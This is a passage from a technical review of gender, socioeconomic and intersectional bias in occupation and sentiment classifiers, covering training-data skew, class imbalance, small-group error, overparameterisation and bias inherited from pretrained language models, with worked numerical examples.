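The gap is the difference between the groups' recognition rates, averaged over happy and sad tweets. It tripled, while the F-score, a measure of overall performance, fell by only 0.04. Han and colleagues got nearly the same result at 80%, with a fairness score of 0.61 and an accuracy of 72.5%, although the two teams share three members. Scarcity is an unlikely explanation, because even the smallest cells in Han and colleagues' training set of 100,000 tweets have about 10,000 each.

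Han and colleagues then removed the skew and varied the share of happy tweets from 20% to 80%. Accuracy changed considerably for most models, but fairness stayed between about 0.82 and 0.90 for all of them, including the mitigated ones. Changing the class sizes therefore moved the unmitigated model's fairness by at most about 0.08, compared with 0.26 when they changed the skew.

Bayes' rule predicts this contrast. Without skew, a group cue is equally common in every class, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't pull the groups apart. Class size still shifts the odds towards the common class, but it does so equally for everyone. The bell-curve model used earlier for nurses and surgeons gives a numerical illustration. Suppose that two occupations' texts lie 2 standard deviations apart, and that the classifier knows each person's group and uses it as well as possible. "Skewed" means that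 each occupation is 80% one group, with the other group in the majority in the other occupation:

| Occupation sizes | Groups | Common occupation: majority / minority recognised | Rare occupation: majority / minority recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | Balanced | 84% / 84% | 84% / 84% |
| 80:20 | Balanced | 95% / 95% | 62% / 62% |
| 50:50 | Skewed | 95% / 62% | 95% / 62% |
| 80:20 | Skewed | 99% / 84% | 84% / 35% |

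In the rows with equal sizes, "common" and "rare" are only labels. Class imbalance alone makes the classifier worse at the rare occupation, equally for both groups. Skew alone opens a gap of 33 points in each occupation. With both, the gap is 15 points in the common occupation and 49 in the rare one. Adding class imbalance to skew therefore hardly changes the average gap, but the minority in the rare occupation, like the female rappers, fares far worse than anyone else.

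The experiments provide less evidence about this combination. Han and colleagues varied the class sizes with the skew fixed at 90%, but they describe the results inconsistently. They first name the unmitigated model as one of two whose fairness was not steady, then write in their summary that all the models were consistent. Subramanian and colleagues report fairness of 0.62, 0.64 and 0.70 for the unmitigated model as the share of happy tweets rises from 70% to 90% at a fixed skew of 80%. Each figure comes from a different test set, and the researchers warn against comparing them, so the increase doesn't show that class imbalance helps. Their paper also includes a classifier for surgeons and nurses, but only with the natural proportions, so it can't separate the causes.

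### When a group has few examples

A group can also be small in the whole dataset without being skewed towards any class. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They used seven datasets, none about occupations, for tasks such as predicting income, reoffending or skin disease. They deleted varying shares of the disadvantaged group, up to all of it, from the training data and left the test data intact. Deleting these people affected fairness less than researchers usually assume. Proxies combined with label bias (wrongly recording good outcomes as bad ones for the disadvantaged group) could affect it far more.

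This does not contradict the tweet experiments, because deleting people at random shrinks a group without changing its mix of outcomes. In the income data, 11% of the women have high incomes, and that would still be true if half the women were deleted at random. Similarly, the odds that a woman is a nurse rather than a surgeon depend on the ratio of female nurses to female surgeons, which random deletion doesn't change. Deletion does, however, leave the model with less information to learn from.

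Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for that loss. They model the error on group g as

error(g) ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total from all groups. The exponents p and q set how quickly error falls as examples are added, while σ_g and τ_g set how much the group's own examples and the total matter, respectively. The last term, δ_g, is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If a developer trained a separate model for each group, τ_g would be 0 because other groups' data would have no effect. σ_g would be 0 if group made no difference to the task, since examples from any group would be equally useful.

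As an example, treat each cell in Bias in Bios as a group, and suppose that σ² and τ² are 1, both exponents are 0.5 and δ is 5%. These values are invented, but the counts are real, with a total of 257,000 biographies:

| Occupation | Women / men in training | Error for women / men | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapper | 88 / 823 | 15.9% / 8.7% | 7.2 points |
| Surgeon | 1,308 / 7,521 | 8.0% / 6.4% | 1.6 points |
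| Personal trainer | 423 / 505 | 10.1% / 9.6% | 0.4 points |

Personal trainers have higher error rates than surgeons but almost no gap, because both genders have equally few examples. The gap for rappers would shrink to 2.3 points if there were ten times as many biographies in the same proportions. A gap that arises because "she" is evidence against "rapper" would not shrink like this, since the proportions, and hence the odds, would stay the same. Enlarging the dataset without changing its proportions can therefore help show whether a gap comes from too few examples or from unequal gender shares.

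Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, again none on occupations. In a set of photographs, a group's error depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group. For book reviews, online courses and incomes, the total number of examples mattered more, which means that examples from one group did a good deal to reduce error on the others. The researchers warn against taking the fitted values literally, because quite different values fit almost equally well.

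*FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives an upper limit on a classifier's combined error and unfairness, in which each cell contributes a term proportional to 1/√n, with n the number of examples in the cell. That term would be about 20 times as large for the 88 female rappers as for the 34,618 female professors. The limit describes only the worst case, but the paper also reports the problem in practice. For large image classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities, the difference between training and test results was more than ten times as large for the fairness measure (equalised odds) as for the error rate. A model that looks fair on its training data may therefore be much less fair to new people.

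### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a way to separate the part of a gap that more data would remove from the part that it would not. Imagine training the same kind of classifier on many random samples of the same size. For each biography, call the most frequent answer the main prediction. A group's error then has three parts:

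error(g) = N_g + B_g + V_g.

Noise, N, comes from errors that even the best possible classifier would make with the available text. Bias, B, arises where the main prediction differs from that best classifier's answer, for instance because the model is too simple. Variance, V, arises where the result of a single training sample departs from the main prediction. (Noise and variance carry weights that can be negative, since departing from a wrong main prediction can make the answer right.) The gap between groups 0 and 1 is

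|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The theorem covers false negative rates in yes-or-no tasks. A false negative rate is 1 minus the TPR, so the theorem also applies to the TPR gap for one occupation against all the rest. For surgeons, the bag-of-words classifier's gap is 16.5 points. If, hypothetically, noise accounted for 30 points of the women's false negative rate and 20 of the men's, bias for 5 points of each, and variance for 10.5 and 4, then noise would account for 10 points of the gap and variance for 6.5. Collecting more biographies of the same kind could remove only the 6.5 points due to variance.

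The effect of a gender cue belongs largely to the noise term, which is the error that even the best possible classifier makes. That classifier uses the cue too, so it would still miss some female surgeons, however much data it had. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap on average unless it gets more information or accepts more bias or variance. Training on rebalanced biographies means accepting some bias, in this technical sense, to offset the difference in noise, whereas fuller biographies would reduce the noise itself.

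They found both kinds of gap in their experiments. In US census data, a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. The gap in false negatives fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000, so much of it came from variance. According to the fitted curves, however, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The gap was much wider among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of the women and 15.7% of the men. The researchers suggest that the recorded variables may explain male managers' pay better than female managers', in which case more detailed job categories might help.

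Small groups do not always have higher error. In the same paper, a model used clinical notes to predict whether intensive care patients would die. Hispanic patients had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4% of patients and White patients made up 70.8%.

### Equal shares are not always the fairest

On the tweets, Han and colleagues' model without bias mitigation was less fair when the training data were exactly balanced than when 40% of the happy tweets were in African American English. They take this as evidence that skewed training data are not the only source of bias. Some gap remained even with equal shares (13 points in the experiment of Subramanian and colleagues), so something other than the counts must have produced it. One group's tweets may be harder to classify, which is a difference in noise. The pretrained model that turns tweets into numbers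 may also already link one variety of English to one sentiment, and a mild skew in the opposite direction could partly cancel such a link. Chance may also have played a part, because the comparison covers only two neighbouring levels of skew on one dataset, and this model's fairness score varied by about a point between runs at the original skew.

Theory also gives reasons to doubt that an equal split is special. Under the formula of Rolf and colleagues, with the same exponents for every group, the training share that minimises error over the whole population is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. If a group is 10% of the population, σ is the same for everyone and p is 1, the best share is 25%, well below half. The share that makes the groups' errors equal could be different again. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds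 that in linear models, data from either group can help both because they share one model, so equal numbers of examples do not mean equal losses from limited data. In experiments in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), sampling groups equally did not necessarily give fairer models than sampling at random.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when a group's share of the training data affects accuracy on that group. Using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, they kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. For some attributes, accuracy on a group was the same whether or not the model had trained on anyone from it. For the most sensitive attribute, the slope was 0.14, meaning a 14-point difference in accuracy between shares of 0% and 100%. Neither a group's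 original rarity nor its original error rate reliably predicted how much its share affected accuracy.

What did predict it was how differently the model represented members of the two groups who belonged to the same class. Alloula and colleagues measure this as a distance between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap). For two classifiers that use the same fixed representations but train on different group shares, they prove that

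|Acc′(g) − Acc″(g)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|,

where ε is an upper limit on the distance, Acc(g) is accuracy on group g and Acc is overall accuracy. If the model barely distinguishes the groups, changing their shares can barely change their accuracy. In two large chest X-ray models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, whereas balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the image raised average group accuracy by about 3 points.

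Gender may matter more in biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues predicted gender from scrubbed biographies with 68% accuracy, which implies an average distance of at least 0.36 between women's and men's texts. At that distance, the theorem would allow accuracy for one gender to change by more than 70 points, so it rules out almost nothing. An occupation classifier's internal representations could be closer together than the texts, and a researcher could measure this before deciding what data to collect. The theorem also covers only two classes, and the experiments changed groups' shares of the whole dataset, so they provide little evidence about skew within an occupation, the kind of skew that had the largest effect in the tweets.

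### Large models that memorise the exceptions

The explanations so far apply to models of any size. Models large enough to fit every training example, which researchers call overparameterised, have a further problem. They can fit even the examples that contradict a misleading cue, so such a model could label every female surgeon in its training data correctly and still mislabel new ones.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains this by how much a model has to memorise. For example, a model that separates nurses from surgeons could rely on the pronoun, which predicts the job correctly for 88% of the people, and memorise the other 2,435. Or it could rely on the descriptions of the work and memorise everyone whose description is unclear. If more than about 12% of the descriptions are unclear, relying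 on the pronoun requires less memorising. Ordinary training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising more people requires larger weights, so in that case it favours the pronoun. The details the model memorises about particular female surgeons don't help it classify new ones.

The researchers make this precise for a simple linear model with many irrelevant "noise" features that it can use to memorise examples. They compare the squared size of the weights, ‖w‖², for the two solutions:

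- using the cue: ‖w‖² ≤ a + b · n_min / s²
- using the real evidence: ‖w‖² ≥ c · n / s²

Here n_min is the number of examples that contradict the cue, n is the total number of examples, s² is the size of the noise features, and a, b and c are constants. When n_min is a small enough fraction of n, the classifier relies on the cue rather than the real evidence. This result depends on the cue being much more reliable than the real evidence, as a pronoun might be compared with a vague biography.

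In their experiments, models predicted whether people in celebrity photographs had blond hair, which is rare among the men in the dataset. Training gave extra weight to the small groups. As the models grew, their average error fell, but the error for the worst group rose from 25.6% to over 60%, even though the largest models made no mistakes on the training data. Models trained without this weighting did badly on the worst group at every size, so the result shows that increasing model size can undo the benefit of reweighting. When simulated data had as many examples that contradicted the cue as fitted it, larger models no longer did worse on the groups that had been smaller, so skew was again a necessary part of the problem.

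*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that avoiding such a cue trades off against predicting well on data like the training data, so a developer who selects models by average test performance may favour models that use the cue. Class imbalance can also harm rare classes in large models without any group cue. In *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025), noise from the common class's examples comes to dominate the weights for the rare class. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that a standard classifier handles both classes well when they are very distinct. When they are moderately distinct and the imbalance is severe, it misses nearly all of the rare class unless the developer shifts the decision boundary in that class's favour. When they are barely distinct, no such shift helps.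 These last two results concern classes, so they would apply to both female and male rappers.

The length of training can also affect the gap. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the quantity that training minimises into a majority part and a minority part. When the minority is small, its part hardly affects the direction of training, so the model first approaches a "stereotypical predictor", the model it would have learned from the majority alone. They prove that the final model lies close to this predictor, which makes the two hard to tell apart during training. In an image task with a minority of about 3%, their weights differed by only 0.6%, but getting from the stereotypical predictor to the final model took 469 more passes through the data. Han and colleagues trained for at most 100 passes and stopped after five without improvement.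 The models and tasks are too different for the numbers to transfer, but a developer who stops when average performance levels off could stop before the model has learned much from the minority.

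## Socioeconomic subgroups and their overlap with gender

Women are concentrated in some occupations and rare in others, but people from poorer countries make up about one in six people in almost every occupation in Bias in Bios, according to the published counts. If those counts are right, a classifier can learn little about a person's job from their country, and any gap in error rates between richer and poorer countries should come from scarce examples or differences in the text. This is hard to test because the economic status label describes a person's country, not their class, and some features of the published counts suggest that the label may be unreliable even for countries.

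### How researchers labelled economic status

The label comes from Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*. They took the first sentence of each biography, which the classifier never sees, and ran it through AIDA-light, an entity linker that matches names in a text, such as a hospital's, to Wikipedia articles. They used the articles to work out which country each person was based in, then used World Bank data to sort the countries into "wealthy" and "rest". "Rest" includes every country not classed as wealthy, so "poorer" here only means "not wealthy".

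The researchers checked just over 200 biographies by hand and found 93% of the labels correct. Most people in the data are from wealthy countries, so overall accuracy can hide many errors in the smaller group. If people from wealthy and poorer countries are equally likely to be mislabeled, and 16.4% of people have the poorer-country label, as in the later version of the data, then about 38% of those labels would be wrong. This is because even a low error rate among the many people from wealthy countries wrongly places a lot of them in the smaller group. The real error rates may differ between the two groups, and the 93% figure alone doesn't show whether they do.

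Most biographies have no economic label. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) report in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* that 28% of biographies have labels for both gender and economic status, which leaves 72,578 in the training set.

### What a country's wealth leaves out

Social scientists usually measure class by education, income and occupation. *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024), a review of how language researchers handle class, adds other factors. The Great British Class Survey, which had more than 160,000 responses, also asked about savings, home ownership, cultural activities and the status of people's friends, and its designers derived seven classes from the answers. People's own sense of their social position also matters, even after accounting for the objective measures. Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy estimate that measuring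 class properly takes at least four questions.

The country label does not measure an individual's socioeconomic status. A surgeon from a rich family in Lagos would count as poorer, and a yoga teacher who grew up in poverty in Ohio would count as wealthy. Migration also makes the label ambiguous, because Subramanian and colleagues describe it as the country where a person is based, whereas a later paper by Han, Baldwin and Cohn calls it the person's home country. A nurse who moved from Manila to London would get a different label under each description.

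Such proxies are common because direct measures are rare. Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy found only about 20 papers in the main archive of language-processing research that dealt with socioeconomic status, and many of those used figures for a whole country or region.

Even with a better label, TPR gaps would miss one way a classifier can disadvantage working-class people. Occupation is itself part of class, but a TPR gap compares people within one occupation, so it holds that part fixed. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of attorneys and 62% of cleaners, whatever their background. It has no TPR gap between classes and satisfies equal opportunity. But if 80 of 100 people from richer families are attorneys and 20 are cleaners, and the reverse holds for people from poorer families, it labels 88% of the first group correctly and 69% of the second. Occupation imbalance alone could therefore put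 working-class people at a large disadvantage if their jobs are rare in the training data, even though it opens little or no gap within an occupation. Bias in Bios can't reveal this harm because its jobs are mostly professional and artistic.

### The four groups

Two genders and two economic categories give four intersectional groups. Han, Baldwin and Cohn list their shares in each occupation of the labelled training data. These are some of the rows, with the last column added up from the others:

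| Occupation | Labelled biographies | Men, wealthy | Men, poorer | Women, wealthy | Women, poorer | All from poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 21,715 | 46.2% | 9.2% | 37.4% | 7.3% | 16.5% |
| Nurse | 3,510 | 7.5% | 1.1% | 76.4% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Surgeon | 2,465 | 72.7% | 12.4% | 12.6% | 2.4% | 14.8% |
| Comedian | 499 | 69.3% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Paralegal | 330 | 12.4% | 2.7% | 70.0% | 14.8% | 17.5% |
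| DJ | 244 | 70.9% | 15.6% | 11.1% | 2.5% | 18.1% |
| Rapper | 221 | 74.7% | 15.4% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| All 28 | 72,578 | 45.1% | 8.9% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 16.4% |

*Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) reports the same data in whole percentages, but its totals row swaps the wealthy and poorer columns.

Across the 28 occupations, the share of people from poorer countries ranges only from 12% of comedians to 18% of DJs and pastors, while the share of women ranges from 10% of rappers to 94% of dietitians. Economic status also hardly overlaps with gender, since 16.3% of the women and 16.5% of the men are from poorer countries. Women from poorer countries are therefore a small group mainly because women and people from poorer countries are both minorities. They are no more concentrated in particular jobs than women in general.

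A classifier that made perfect use of whether a person comes from a poorer or a wealthy country would seldom change its prediction. Being from a poorer country is only 1.08 times as common among nurses as among surgeons, whereas "she" is 6.13 times as common. For the earlier biography, whose text favours surgeon by 3 to 1, the probability of nurse is 32% without any cue, 33% if the person is from a poorer country, and 31% if the country is wealthy. Even between comedians and DJs, the two occupations that differ most, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

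Scarcity is a more plausible source of gaps. The percentages imply that the people from poorer countries in the labelled training data include only about 59 female surgeons, 39 male nurses, six female DJs and two female rappers. If the unlabelled biographies have the same mix, the whole training set has about eight such rappers. A classifier may have too few examples of these people to learn how they describe their work, though that matters only to the extent that they describe it differently from everyone else in the job.

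People from poorer countries may well describe their work differently. A surgeon in Kampala probably lists hospitals and qualifications that seldom appear in the training data, even if the work is the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues connect their work to a related idea, differential subgroup validity, which means that the information a model uses may predict the outcome better for some groups than for others. The bell-curve model can illustrate how large the effect might be. Suppose the texts of two equally common occupations are 3 standard deviations apart for people from wealthy countries, but only 2 apart for people from poorer ones. A classifier that picks the more likely occupation would correctly classify 93% of the first group and 84% of the second. Balancing the groups' shares within each occupation would not remove this 9-point gap, because it does not depend on skew.

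### Labels that may carry no information

The share of people labelled as coming from poorer countries is similar across the 28 occupations, which is a reason to doubt the label. "Paralegal" is a job title used mainly in a few rich English-speaking countries, yet the table has a slightly larger share of paralegals from poorer countries (17.5%) than of software engineers (16.2%). A chi-squared test, which compares the spread of the 28 shares with what chance alone would produce, gives a value of about 37. Chance alone would give a value above 40.1 one time in twenty, so the counts are compatible with a label that has no connection to occupation.

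The share of biographies with a label is just as even across occupations. Dividing the labelled counts by the full training counts gives 28.3% for professors, 28.4% for personal trainers, and between 27.9% and 28.8% for nurses, physicians, surgeons, teachers and paralegals. Rappers, at 24.3%, are the only exception among the eight occupations for which the report's earlier counts allow the comparison. The similarity between professors and personal trainers is unexpected because entity linking works only if the first sentence names a place or an institution. Professors usually name their university there, while personal trainers often have no such employer to name, so the linker should label a much larger share of professors.

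The even rate could mean that researchers labelled nearly everyone in a random sample of biographies, but that would not explain why the share from poorer countries is also flat.

Subramanian and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the labels and only nurses and surgeons, report that 97.5% of the nurses were from wealthy economies. The figure in the later table is 84%. Sampling can't account for the difference. Their training, development and test sets had about 20,100 people in total, so even if all of them had been nurses, only about 500 would have been from poorer countries. The later training set alone has about 560 such nurses, so it must include people whom the earlier data either labelled differently or left out.

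Subramanian and colleagues give no figure for surgeons, so it is unclear whether the earlier labels were skewed by occupation. If 97.5% of surgeons were from wealthy countries, the same share as nurses, there was no skew. If only 85% were, being from a poorer country would have been six times as common among surgeons as among nurses, and nearly as strong a cue to occupation as "she".

One possible explanation is that the labels became attached to the wrong biographies when researchers moved them to a fresh copy of the dataset. Shuffled labels would make the labelling rate and the share of poorer countries the same in every occupation and for both genders. The published tables can't confirm this conjecture, but a researcher with the data could test it by training a model to predict economic status from the biographies. If the labels are right, this should be easy, because biographies often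 mention cities and universities. Until someone runs this test, results for economic status on the later data deserve much less trust than results for gender.

### Failing a combination while passing each attribute

Researchers often measure fairness one attribute at a time. *What's in a Name?* (2019), for instance, computes one TPR gap between two racial categories and another between two genders for each occupation. Such gaps can miss a problem that affects only a combination, because the rate for women is an average over the women in each economic category:

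TPR(women, y) = Σ P(e | women, y) × TPR(women, e, y), summing over economic categories e.

A small category has little weight in this average. The shares of surgeons in the four-group table give an example. Suppose that a classifier recognises 80% of the surgeons in three of the groups but only 40% of the women from poorer countries:

| Surgeons recognised | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
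| Wealthy countries | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Poorer countries | 40% | 80% | 74% |
| All countries | 74% | 80% | 79% |

Comparing women with men would show a gap of 6 points, as would comparing poorer countries with wealthy ones. The 40-point shortfall appears only in the combined table. Single-attribute gaps can even vanish when the combined groups differ. For example, if all four groups were the same size and the classifier recognised 90% of wealthy women and poorer men but 50% of poorer women and wealthy men, every single-attribute rate would be 70%.

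Subramanian and colleagues use the term "gerrymandering" for making a model fairer to one group at the expense of another, which can leave it fair on each attribute separately but unfair to some combinations. To detect this, they evaluate every group defined by fixing some or all of the attributes. Gender and economic status give eight groups: women, men, wealthy people, poorer people and the four combinations. The number grows quickly with more attributes. Their second dataset, which contains tweets for detecting hate speech, records four attributes of each tweet's author and has 80 such groups, many of which are bound to be small.

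### Results without mitigation

Subramanian and colleagues' model without bias mitigation had an F-score of 0.955 on nurses and surgeons. The TPRs of the eight groups differed from the overall TPR by 10 points on average, and the worst group's differed by 35. With such a high F-score, the overall TPR was too high for any group to be 35 points above it, so the worst group was below it, and the classifier recognised at most 65% of that group's members.

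The researchers do not name that group. If it was male nurses from poorer countries, the test set would contain only about ten of them, based on the reported gender and country shares, so a few people could account for much of the shortfall. The result shows that a classifier with excellent overall performance can do badly on a small group, but not that economic status was the reason.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn's 2022 paper covers all 28 occupations. Their unmitigated model, a small neural network on top of BERT, was right 81.5% of the time and had a fairness score of 55.5%, compared with a perfect score of 100%. This looks alarming, but the way they compute it matters. For each occupation, they add up the differences between each group's TPR and the overall TPR:

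gap(y) = Σ |TPR(g, y) − TPR(y)|, summing over the four groups g.

They then take the root mean square over occupations, which is 44.5 points here, and subtract it from 100.

With only women and men, this sum equals the ordinary TPR gap. Splitting each gender into two economic categories counts every difference twice, so a gender gap of about 22 points would be enough to produce the 44.5 even if economic status had no effect. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar RMS gender gap of 20.3 points with the bag-of-words classifier, although the models differ. Random variation in the smallest groups would also raise the sum. The four-group score therefore provides almost no evidence of an economic gap beyond the gender gap.

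*Fair Enough* examines three occupations in more detail by comparing two versions of one unmitigated model, saved after five and nine passes through the training data, with identical settings and the same random seed. Both versions recognised professors about equally well in all four groups. For DJs, the nine-pass version had a gender gap but little economic gap, while the five-pass version had gaps on both attributes but recognised more DJs overall. For paralegals, the five-pass version had smaller gaps on both attributes, which made it fairer by the standard of equal opportunity, but it recognised substantially fewer people in every group.

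An economic gap that appears or disappears with four more training passes is weak evidence about how classifiers treat people from poorer countries. Group size may explain why the results were stable for professors but not for DJs. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, it includes about 600 female professors from poorer countries but only two female DJs. Correctly classifying one more of those two DJs would raise their TPR by 50 percentage points.

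### Evidence about class from other language tasks

Studies of other tasks examine class more directly. For *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) collected 95,000 utterances from 19 television shows and films and labelled each show by the class and race of its main characters. They chose fiction partly to avoid collecting sensitive information about real people. They then tested speech recognition, language modelling and grammar correction.

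Three speech recognition systems made fewer errors on American shows about higher-class characters and on shows about white characters. For language models, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. In the American shows, average perplexity for Black characters was 329 in lower-class shows and 260 in middle- and upper-class ones. For white characters, it fell from 275 in lower-class shows to 229 in middle-class ones and 206 in those spanning the middle and upper classes, but rose to 302 in upper-class shows.

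Grammar correction models changed lower-class speech more often. One of them replaced the Scottish slang word for heroin in *Trainspotting*, turning "off the skag" into "off the grid". All four models made the smallest edits to upper-class speech, but the size of their edits followed no consistent order across the other classes.

The main weakness of this evidence is the small number of shows. The upper-class white American category contains only *Arrested Development*, and the middle-class one only *Big Little Lies*, so a difference between them could reflect the writers' style or the subject matter as easily as class. The researchers also couldn't separate the speakers, so every character in a show has the same class label. They argue that labelling individual characters would probably make the differences clearer, which is plausible but untested.

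If the pattern holds for real people, it could affect occupation classifiers by weakening the evidence they get from text. A model that represents working-class wording less accurately would be worse at distinguishing similar jobs, as in the example with texts 2 and 3 standard deviations apart. However, *Classist Tools* does not measure errors in predicting occupation. Scripted dialogue also differs greatly from the polished third-person prose of online biographies, where people may remove wording that indicates class.

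In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI (2026) tested whether language models favour one class when asked to choose. They wrote 40 question templates and filled each with six pairs of class labels, such as "upper class" and "working class". In one template, the model must choose which of two people a firm should hire for a job with important clients, based on first impressions of their clothing. The team gave the resulting 240 questions to 13 models, most from 2025, and two annotators judged each of the 3,120 answers.

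The share of biased answers ranged from 0.42% (one answer in 240) for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75% for Mistral's small model. Questions about lifestyle produced biased answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% for questions about education and skills. The rate was 18.9% for upper against upper-middle class, which are neighbours, and 10.6% for upper against working class. These figures don't support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that bias is strongest between distant classes.

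We can infer little about occupation errors from these rates, because *SocioEval* counts a refusal as unbiased and the models with the lowest rates refused most often. Nothing in an occupation classification task should prompt a refusal, since the person asking wants a job title and never mentions class. A classifier could still make more mistakes about working-class people because of how they write or which employers they name. Kumar and colleagues report that indirect signs of class, such as a neighbourhood, led to biased answers without triggering refusals. Such signs are closer to what a biography or CV contains.

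Survey data would allow a more direct test, because many questionnaires ask about education and income as well as jobs. A researcher could take job descriptions that experts had already coded, run an automated coder on them and compare TPRs by education within each occupation. Comparing accuracy across occupations would show whether the coder does worse on the jobs that people with less education usually hold. It would also help to compare answers of similar length, since "factory work" gives a coder less information than "quality control technician".

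CV data are plentiful but less suitable. In the CV dataset behind *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis*, the supplied occupation codes were only 63% accurate, so the researchers replaced them with codes from a language model. They then found that women and Black graduates gained less from changing jobs than men and white graduates did. Coding errors that differed between these groups could distort this comparison. But the study includes only people with at least a bachelor's degree, so its data can't show whether automated coding works less well for people without one.

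## Imbalance inherited from pretraining in large language models

Developers first pretrain a language model on huge amounts of general text, where it learns to predict missing or upcoming words. If "she" appears near "nurse" more often than "he" does, the model learns to expect this. To make an occupation classifier, developers then fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on labelled biographies. Imbalance can enter at either stage. In experiments with BERT, training on the labelled biographies alone produced TPR gaps, but balancing the genders in the biographies did not close the gaps. Users of newer models can skip fine-tuning and ask the model for a person's occupation, which leaves no labelled training set to balance.

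### Changing the model, then the biographies

The bias transfer hypothesis is that associations learned in pretraining carry over into the errors of the fine-tuned model. Researchers can test it by altering the pretrained model while keeping the labelled biographies fixed, then altering the biographies while keeping the model fixed. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) reports both tests with BERT on Bias in Bios. The results mostly agree with similar experiments that Steed, Panda and others ran on the same data in 2022.

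Baksi and colleagues used the scrubbed biographies, which contain no pronouns, so their classifier could detect gender only through proxies. They measured each occupation's gap by dividing women's TPR by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. For the surgeons in the earlier bag-of-words experiment, the ratio would be 54.5/71, or 0.77.

They altered the pretrained model in two ways. In one, they replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, which removes the effect of pretraining, and averaged the results of five runs. In the other, they kept the pretrained weights but added random noise to the word embeddings. Neither alteration changed the gaps much. The result with random weights is more informative because that model has no learned associations between gender and occupation before fine-tuning, so it must have learned the gap from the biographies. Adding noise is a weaker test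 because the noise doesn't target gender, and fine-tuning may undo its effect.

The researchers also measured the associations in the pretrained model directly, using short templates such as "she works as a nurse". For each occupation they computed

PRB = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he),

where PRB stands for pronoun ranking bias, p is the probability with the occupation visible and π the probability with it hidden. Suppose that a model gives "she" a probability of 0.7 when it sees "nurse" and 0.4 when the job is hidden, and gives "he" 0.3 and 0.6. The PRB is then 1.25, which means that seeing "nurse" multiplies the odds of "she" against "he" by 3.5.

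They then fitted a regression across occupations to see which predicts the TPR ratio better, the pretrained association or the share of women in the labelled biographies:

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × PRB + β₂ × share of women.

The coefficient on the share of women was larger, and Baksi and colleagues conclude that the labelled data matter more. The larger coefficient is weaker evidence than the experiment with random weights. A share runs from 0 to 1 while PRB is a difference of logarithms, so the sizes of the coefficients depend on the units unless researchers first put both variables on a common scale. The two variables are also correlated, because the pretraining text and the biographies describe much the same labour market. With only 28 occupations, a regression can't reliably separate their effects.

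If gender imbalance in the labelled data caused the gap, balancing the data should shrink it. Baksi and colleagues tried this by discarding biographies of the majority gender in each occupation. The gaps in pretrained BERT stayed the same no matter how much they rebalanced the data. They report that rebalancing affected only models without pretraining. This fits poorly with their abstract, which states that even slight changes to the co-occurrence rates in the fine-tuning data significantly affect the model's bias.

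The researchers searched BERT's vocabulary for common words whose representations were closest to "he" and "she", deleted the top 75 from the biographies and fine-tuned again. This did narrow the pretrained model's gap in every occupation, so the gap depended on gendered vocabulary in the biographies but not on how many women and men each occupation had.

One explanation is that pretraining already linked those words to occupations. A model that associates "husband" with women, and women with nursing, could keep this link after fine-tuning on balanced data, whereas a model that starts from random weights has only the balanced data to learn from. If so, pretraining matters more than the paper's title implies. Another possibility is that women and men with the same job title describe different work, which balancing the counts would not change. If that were the only cause, balancing would have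 no effect on the models without pretraining either, so the reported difference between the two kinds of model favours the first explanation.

Han and colleagues, by contrast, saw TPR gaps shrink as they balanced the biographies. But they kept BERT's weights fixed, made the occupations equal in size, and repeated rare biographies, whereas Baksi and colleagues discarded common ones. By the published training counts, discarding biographies to balance the nurses by gender would leave only 2,254 of 12,316 and make nurses rare compared with physicians, whose numbers would hardly change. Scrubbing the text had also already removed the strongest gender cues, which left rebalancing with less to correct.

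### Asking a model for the occupation

A prompted classifier needs no examples. The user gives a language model the biography and a list of occupations and asks it to choose one, as in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*. The odds formula for nurses and surgeons still applies, but the model's prior odds and its likelihood ratio for "she" now depend on the pretraining text, any later training and the wording of the prompt, rather than on a table of training counts.

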